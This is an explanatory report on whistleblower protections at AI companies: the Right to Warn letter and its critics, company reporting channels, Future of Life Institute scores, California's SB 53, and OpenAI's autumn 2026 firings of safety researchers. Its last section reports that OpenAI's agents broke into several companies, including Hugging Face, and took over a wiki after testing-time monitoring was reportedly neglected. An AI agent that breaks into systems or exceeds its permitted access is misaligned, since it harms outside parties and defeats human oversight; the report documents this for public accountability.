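Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, called the letter a serious error, in comments that Mowshowitz collected. He supported some form of whistleblower protection but thought that leaks from leading AI companies could be "outright dangerous". He also thought the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they judged necessary. He would have preferred a narrower request to discuss risk without revealing confidential material.

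"Carte blanche" is an exaggeration where a good process exists, because employees would have to use it first. It is more accurate before a company has set one up, when the letter would let people go straight to the public. The letter also has no exception for information that is itself dangerous, such as a method for getting a model to help make a weapon.

Achiam's narrower request would not have helped with the problem that Jacob Hilton, another signatory, described. Hilton thought OpenAI's published framework for testing its models for dangerous abilities was well drafted. But if the company gave the testing team too little time, the team might have nobody to tell except the company. Going public would breach confidentiality and could lead to dismissal and a lawsuit. Under Achiam's rule, an employee could say that rushed testing is dangerous in general, but not that OpenAI had rushed its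 tests.

Achiam also worried about trust, arguing that company leaders had long let staff discuss AI risk in public provided they kept secrets, and that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if they feared a leak. Amanda Askell, who worked at Anthropic and had not signed the letter, replied that colleagues there had sought her ethical advice on product launches, knowing that she might delay them. Her experience shows that staff will tolerate an internal critic they consider reasonable, but not that they would be as open with someone who might later talk to a reporter, which was Achiam's main fear.

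Mowshowitz supported the first three principles but thought the fourth would do more harm than good as written. He doubted that any promise not to retaliate would be credible. He preferred to rely on conscience, with people breaking the rules and accepting the consequences if they believed the danger was great enough. He thought it reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist people who raise the alarm, even if the companies might still fire them. This would spare employees the worst penalties, but only those willing to lose their jobs would speak.

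Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, another signatory, argued that the main purpose was to get companies to create a reporting process that people would use. The fourth principle gives companies a reason to do so, because the better the process, the less often anyone will be entitled to go around it. This is the best argument for including the principle, though it depends on companies accepting it.

Casey Newton complained in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that the signatories had offered few details. The only specific allegation Kokotajlo made in the *New York Times* was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Newton accepted that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail, and agreed that staff should be able to talk about the risks they see. But he wanted the signatories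 to connect their worries to particular products and to say what safe development would look like. The letter is therefore weak evidence that any company was behaving dangerously, although its case for letting staff speak does not depend on proof of dangerous behavior.

### How it compares with AI Lab Watch's request

The letter's demands went much further than AI Lab Watch's had four days earlier. It called for an anonymous reporting process, outside recipients for reports, an end to enforcing existing nondisparagement terms, and protection for some people who reveal trade secrets.

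AI Lab Watch called on companies to give up nondisparagement agreements altogether, while the letter objected to them only where they prevent risk-related criticism. AI Lab Watch's exception for dangerous information addresses part of Achiam's objection.

Stein-Perlman mentioned the letter in an undated list of modest requests to companies on his personal LessWrong page. Under "Whistleblower protections?", he wrote that he was not sure what to ask for and that "Right to Warn is a starting point". He thought an anonymous internal way to report breaches of a company's safety policies was clearly good but probably not enough. In a separate list for Anthropic, he suggested that it should probably encourage staff to discuss their views with outsiders, as long as they made clear they were not speaking for the company and kept its secrets. This is close to the letter's third principle, although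 "secrets" could cover far more than trade secrets.

In *Safety consultations for AI lab employees*, an AI Lab Watch post that does not mention the letter, he also offered to connect potential whistleblowers with people who could help them. A reader asked for strong evidence that he could be trusted with confidential conversations, since people would be risking a lot. He replied that he could not really provide any, but that people could get good advice without trusting him, for example from Kelsey Piper. He added that ideally he would have a proper system for anonymous communication. The letter's second principle was meant to provide such a system, so that employees would not have to depend on one person's discretion.

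### How the companies responded

OpenAI told the *New York Times* that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", and would keep talking to governments and other groups. It did not commit to any of the four principles. Platformer noted that OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline, but the letter asked for a process that also reached regulators and an independent organisation.

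OpenAI had also just set up a Safety and Security Committee. According to SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024), its members were Altman, three board members and five engineering executives. Because Altman was OpenAI's chief executive, the committee could not be the independent body the signatories wanted.

Google declined to comment. The closest thing to a response from Anthropic in Mowshowitz's account of the reactions is Askell's remark that the company had an anonymous hotline for concerns about compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy. She was giving her own opinion and did not say whether Anthropic would accept the letter's principles.

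Later that summer, several senators asked OpenAI to commit to removing any other terms that could penalise staff for public criticism, such as the power to exclude them from share sales. OpenAI only repeated its earlier assurance about vested equity. Stein-Perlman called the reply frustrating because OpenAI had ignored the question about sales. OpenAI had also left that part of the Right to Warn letter's first principle open.

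No company appears to have adopted the four principles as written. Anthropic's promise of October 2024 comes close to the first, but it concerns criticism and does not protect people who publish confidential information. California's later AI safety law, SB 53, does not protect public disclosure either. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, say it covers reports within the company, to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities. In August 2026, more than two years after the letter, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch were still urging Congress to protect AI whistleblowers in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

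## How internal reporting channels work and which companies improved them

An internal reporting channel is a company's procedure for staff to raise concerns with managers, a designated officer or the board. The Right to Warn letter called for reports to reach regulators and an independent organisation as well. The channels AI companies have built mostly send reports to the company itself, so how well they work depends heavily on who reads a report and what that person must do about it.

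### A report through Anthropic's anonymous line

By July 2024 Anthropic had an anonymous line for reporting breaches of its RSP. After McCandlish mentioned it in the LessWrong discussion of the company's contracts, a reader asked how it worked, and an Anthropic employee went through the steps. The employee remembered that there was a shortcut link but not its name, and had to search a list for it. The link led to a two-page document on what the line covered, who could use it and how.

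The document linked to a reporting platform run by an outside company. The link worked from any device, so an engineer could report from a personal computer or after leaving Anthropic. To report that a team had skipped a test the RSP required, the engineer would describe what happened, optionally attach documents, and receive a random password. The engineer could use the password to log in later, add information, and exchange messages without giving a name.

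The report went by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the RSP. McCandlish held that role at the time. Someone who did not trust him could instead go to the board through Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. A reader objected that this left no good route for a complaint about Dario. The employee expected Daniela to handle such a complaint properly but could see why it might be uncomfortable, and offered to suggest adding another director as a contact. When another reader asked whether any director was independent enough, the employee replied that the company's trust would appoint a majority of the board from late that year.

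The employee had no solution for reports whose details reveal who wrote them, beyond Anthropic's promise not to retaliate. They said that in practice they would just post the concern in a company chat channel, and were confident colleagues would welcome it. That is a good sign about the culture as this person experienced it, but the reporting line is meant for people who don't share that confidence.

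The October 2024 RSP made the anonymous reporting line a public commitment, but the written procedure stayed private for another fourteen months.

### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI (2026) says its Integrity Line, which staff can use anonymously at any hour, began in April 2024, the month before Piper's first article. It published its whistleblowing policy that October, after the public row over its exit agreements and the complaint to the SEC. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* described the policy as general, with few specific protections, and noted that reports went through the company's legal team, which would have to defend OpenAI in any dispute that followed. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had no specific timelines for acknowledging or resolving reports.

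The current version, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), is dated 12 January 2026 and does include timelines. It separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns". Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, including intentional violations of OpenAI's AI safety rules. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. This is close to what the Right to Warn signatories meant by a risk-related concern.

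When someone reports misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who gathers documents and interviews people. The person who made the report should normally get an update within 30 days. In some cases, including those about retaliation, OpenAI may also contact them 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask whether anyone has punished them.

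OpenAI responds to an AI safety concern with a review, which it expressly distinguishes from a formal investigation. It encourages staff to raise the concern in ordinary discussions first, but they can take it to the Compliance team or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can pass the concern to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also conclude that the matter is a business decision that the appropriate people have already made. OpenAI sets no deadline for the review.

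An engineer might report that a team had two days to test a model instead of two months. If managers deliberately broke a written testing rule, the engineer has reported misconduct and should get an investigator. If there was no such rule, Compliance may only need to confirm that the executives who set the schedule understood the risk. One argument for this limited review is that compliance officers are poorly placed to overrule researchers on a technical disagreement. But this review offers little to an engineer who objects that the executives understood the risk and went ahead anyway.

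OpenAI also tells staff that they can go to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without informing the company first. It names the California attorney general's hotline. It does not list journalists or safety nonprofits among these outside channels, and its policy gives "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as an example of misconduct. Staff may reveal trade secrets only in legally protected disclosures.

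Staff in the European Union have somewhat more freedom. According to an appendix, EU law may protect people who go public if they have already reported a concern and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. This resembles the Right to Warn letter's fourth principle, but OpenAI offers nothing similar to its staff in San Francisco.

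### The campaign to publish the policies

In July 2025 the whistleblower support group AIWI began a campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. More than 35 people and organisations signed, including former AI company employees, lawyers and academics. According to the campaign's open call, *AI Companies*, OpenAI had a public policy, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI did not.

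AIWI wanted every company to at least publish its policy. It hoped they would also publish results, such as how many reports they received, how many were anonymous and how many people left after reporting. It argued that companies had little to lose, because a reporting procedure contains no trade secrets.

It argued in part that many insiders did not know or trust their own company's channel. One person in its anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using it, and another felt uncomfortable even asking how it worked. A few quotations can't show how common these fears are, but publishing the policy would ease the problem they describe, because employees could read it without asking a manager.

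AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites SEC figures showing that about three quarters of successful SEC whistleblowers had first raised their concern inside the company, as had the people in 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented. The 95% figure is less alarming than it looks, because if most people report internally first, most of those who suffer retaliation will have done so too, and a company can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. Still, the figure is a good reason for employees to find out how a channel works before using it.

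Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer that one company had sent a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. He would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

Anthropic published its policy in December 2025. AIWI called it partial because it covers only breaches of the RSP, while lawbreaking and other misconduct are covered by policies that remain private. Anthropic committed to internal and external reviews of how well the system works, and AIWI said no other leading AI company had publicly made that commitment. Anthropic did not say whether it would publish the results.

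The weakness readers had pointed out in July 2024 remained. Jared Kaplan had replaced McCandlish as Responsible Scaling Officer, and a report about the officer's own conduct went to Anthropic's president, still Daniela Amodei.

OpenAI's revised policy followed less than a month later. The Information's headline was about OpenAI one-upping Anthropic, and the sequence fits Stein-Perlman's argument that one company's public commitment can prompt its competitors to act. But California had passed a law on AI whistleblowers a few months earlier, and OpenAI's new policy refers to it directly, so the law may have mattered at least as much as the rivalry.

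### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

OpenAI and Anthropic made their main 2024 changes publicly. Most of what outsiders know about the other companies' channels comes from 2025 and 2026, when the Future of Life Institute began asking them detailed questions.

Google DeepMind's staff come under Google's Code of Conduct, which is public and forbids retaliation. Nobody outside Google can read the detailed procedures, but in late 2025 Google told the Future of Life Institute that it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. It also said that staff could go to regulators if it missed a deadline. As Google describes them, these procedures are better than anything OpenAI or Anthropic has published.

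Meta shares its whistleblower policy only with the people it covers. By mid-2026 it was preparing a separate procedure for AI risks that would send anonymous reports to its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Meta was also enforcing a nondisparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy who had written a critical memoir. She faced a $50,000 fine for each breach. Staff would probably consider her case when deciding whether to trust the new procedure.

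xAI has no public policy. It told the institute in 2025 that staff could report anonymously, but it described no technical measures to protect their identity and no timelines. In 2026 it did not return the survey.

The institute cites Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as examples of large companies that are open about their whistleblowing systems, though it does not grade Microsoft. It says such openness can include publishing annual statistics, which AIWI wanted from the AI companies.

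### The Future of Life Institute's scores

The institute has scored the quality of companies' whistleblowing policies three times, out of 10.

| Company | July 2025 | November 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The Future of Life Institute used the same formula in July and November 2025, marking the same 29 items in five groups, averaging each group, and then averaging the five results. But the evidence changed between the two rounds. The marks depend on public documents and companies' survey answers, and a company gets a zero wherever there is no information. Google's score more than tripled in four months although its detailed policies remained private. Anthropic's nearly doubled, and the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency*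 (2025) noted that the company still had no public policy but had supplied more details in the survey. Much of the apparent improvement probably came from companies answering survey questions.

The institute's scoring can reward secrecy. In November it gave Anthropic, Google and OpenAI full marks, 10 each, for protecting staff who go to the media after other routes fail. In the survey, OpenAI had claimed broad protection for outside disclosures, but its attached note mentioned only government agencies. By summer 2026, Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's revision were public, and Anthropic's mark on this item had fallen to 0 and OpenAI's to 5, while Google, which had published no such policy, kept its 10.

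At least one mark looks like a mistake. In summer 2026, OpenAI's score for whether anonymous reporters can exchange messages with investigators fell from 10 to 0, although its new policy describes this. OpenAI also went from 0 to 10 on both timeline items, though its deadlines appear only in the procedure for misconduct. The marks are noisy enough that the gap between 5.4 and 5.7 means very little.

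Every company scored zero in every round on monitoring for retaliation for a full year after an investigation. Anthropic also scored zero in 2026 for having no separate route for complaints about senior executives, the same objection raised in 2024.

The Future of Life Institute also asks a panel of experts to grade each company's overall governance, including how it has treated people who spoke up. In summer 2026 Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Of the nine companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. The reviewers thought OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta had not lived up to their policies. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades do not reflect what happened at OpenAI that autumn.

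### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. Developers may not retaliate against covered employees for telling the authorities that the company has broken the law's rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute lists matching provisions in an Illinois law, SB 315.

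The threshold is high. The engineer with the two-day test would have to argue that the short schedule created a catastrophic danger or broke the law, when they may know only that the team had too little time to find out. Transformer also noted that SB 53 defines employees more narrowly than SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed.

In the European Union, the general Whistleblowing Directive of 2019 covers violations of the AI Act. The directive protects current and former employees, contractors, job applicants and suppliers, and it can protect people who go public in the limited circumstances described in OpenAI's appendix. In November 2025, the EU opened a secure online tool for reporting concerns about AI companies.

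The United States has no equivalent federal law. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with some support from both parties. Transformer wrote in December 2025 that it was unlikely to pass soon, and in August 2026 campaigners were still asking Congress to act. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that much would depend on how such a law defined risk. A law that protected reports of illegal conduct or threats to public health might not cover someone worried about an AI system's power to persuade people.

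### The firings at OpenAI in autumn 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into several companies, including the software company Hugging Face. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a letter from twenty House Democrats covered by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers took this account from the *New York Times*.

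If the account is right, the warning reached people who could have acted on it, so a better hotline would not have helped. Under OpenAI's procedure for AI safety concerns, Compliance could have reviewed the warning and concluded that the appropriate people had already made the decision.

OpenAI was also slow to tell the public about its agents' behaviour. When its agents took over a German wiki site, the company reportedly knew for months but disclosed it only after independent researchers had found out (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). OpenAI has accepted that it needs clearer standards for disclosing such incidents.

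Around the end of September, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The researchers called this a pretext, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that OpenAI had allowed to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that he was losing his job over how he had communicated with METR. Balesni wrote that the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety groups, and that he had never shared its intellectual property.

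Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to turn it off.

OpenAI told NPR that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a memo to staff, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The House Democrats wrote in their letter that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that disappearing messages were turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. That setting would explain the company's suspicion, but it doesn't show what the researchers told him.

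Without knowing what the researchers shared, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished whistleblowers or enforced an ordinary confidentiality rule. Wang warned that remaining staff would conclude they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside safety groups. Staff might well think so even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because the company has not publicly explained what employees may share with outsiders.

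The law probably would not help the three researchers. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI quoted by Nolan, said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety organisations. He thought there probably shouldn't be one, but reserved judgement on whether the firings were right. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, took the firings as evidence that it is dangerous to let AI companies regulate themselves. The House Democrats gave OpenAI until 13 November to say what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them.
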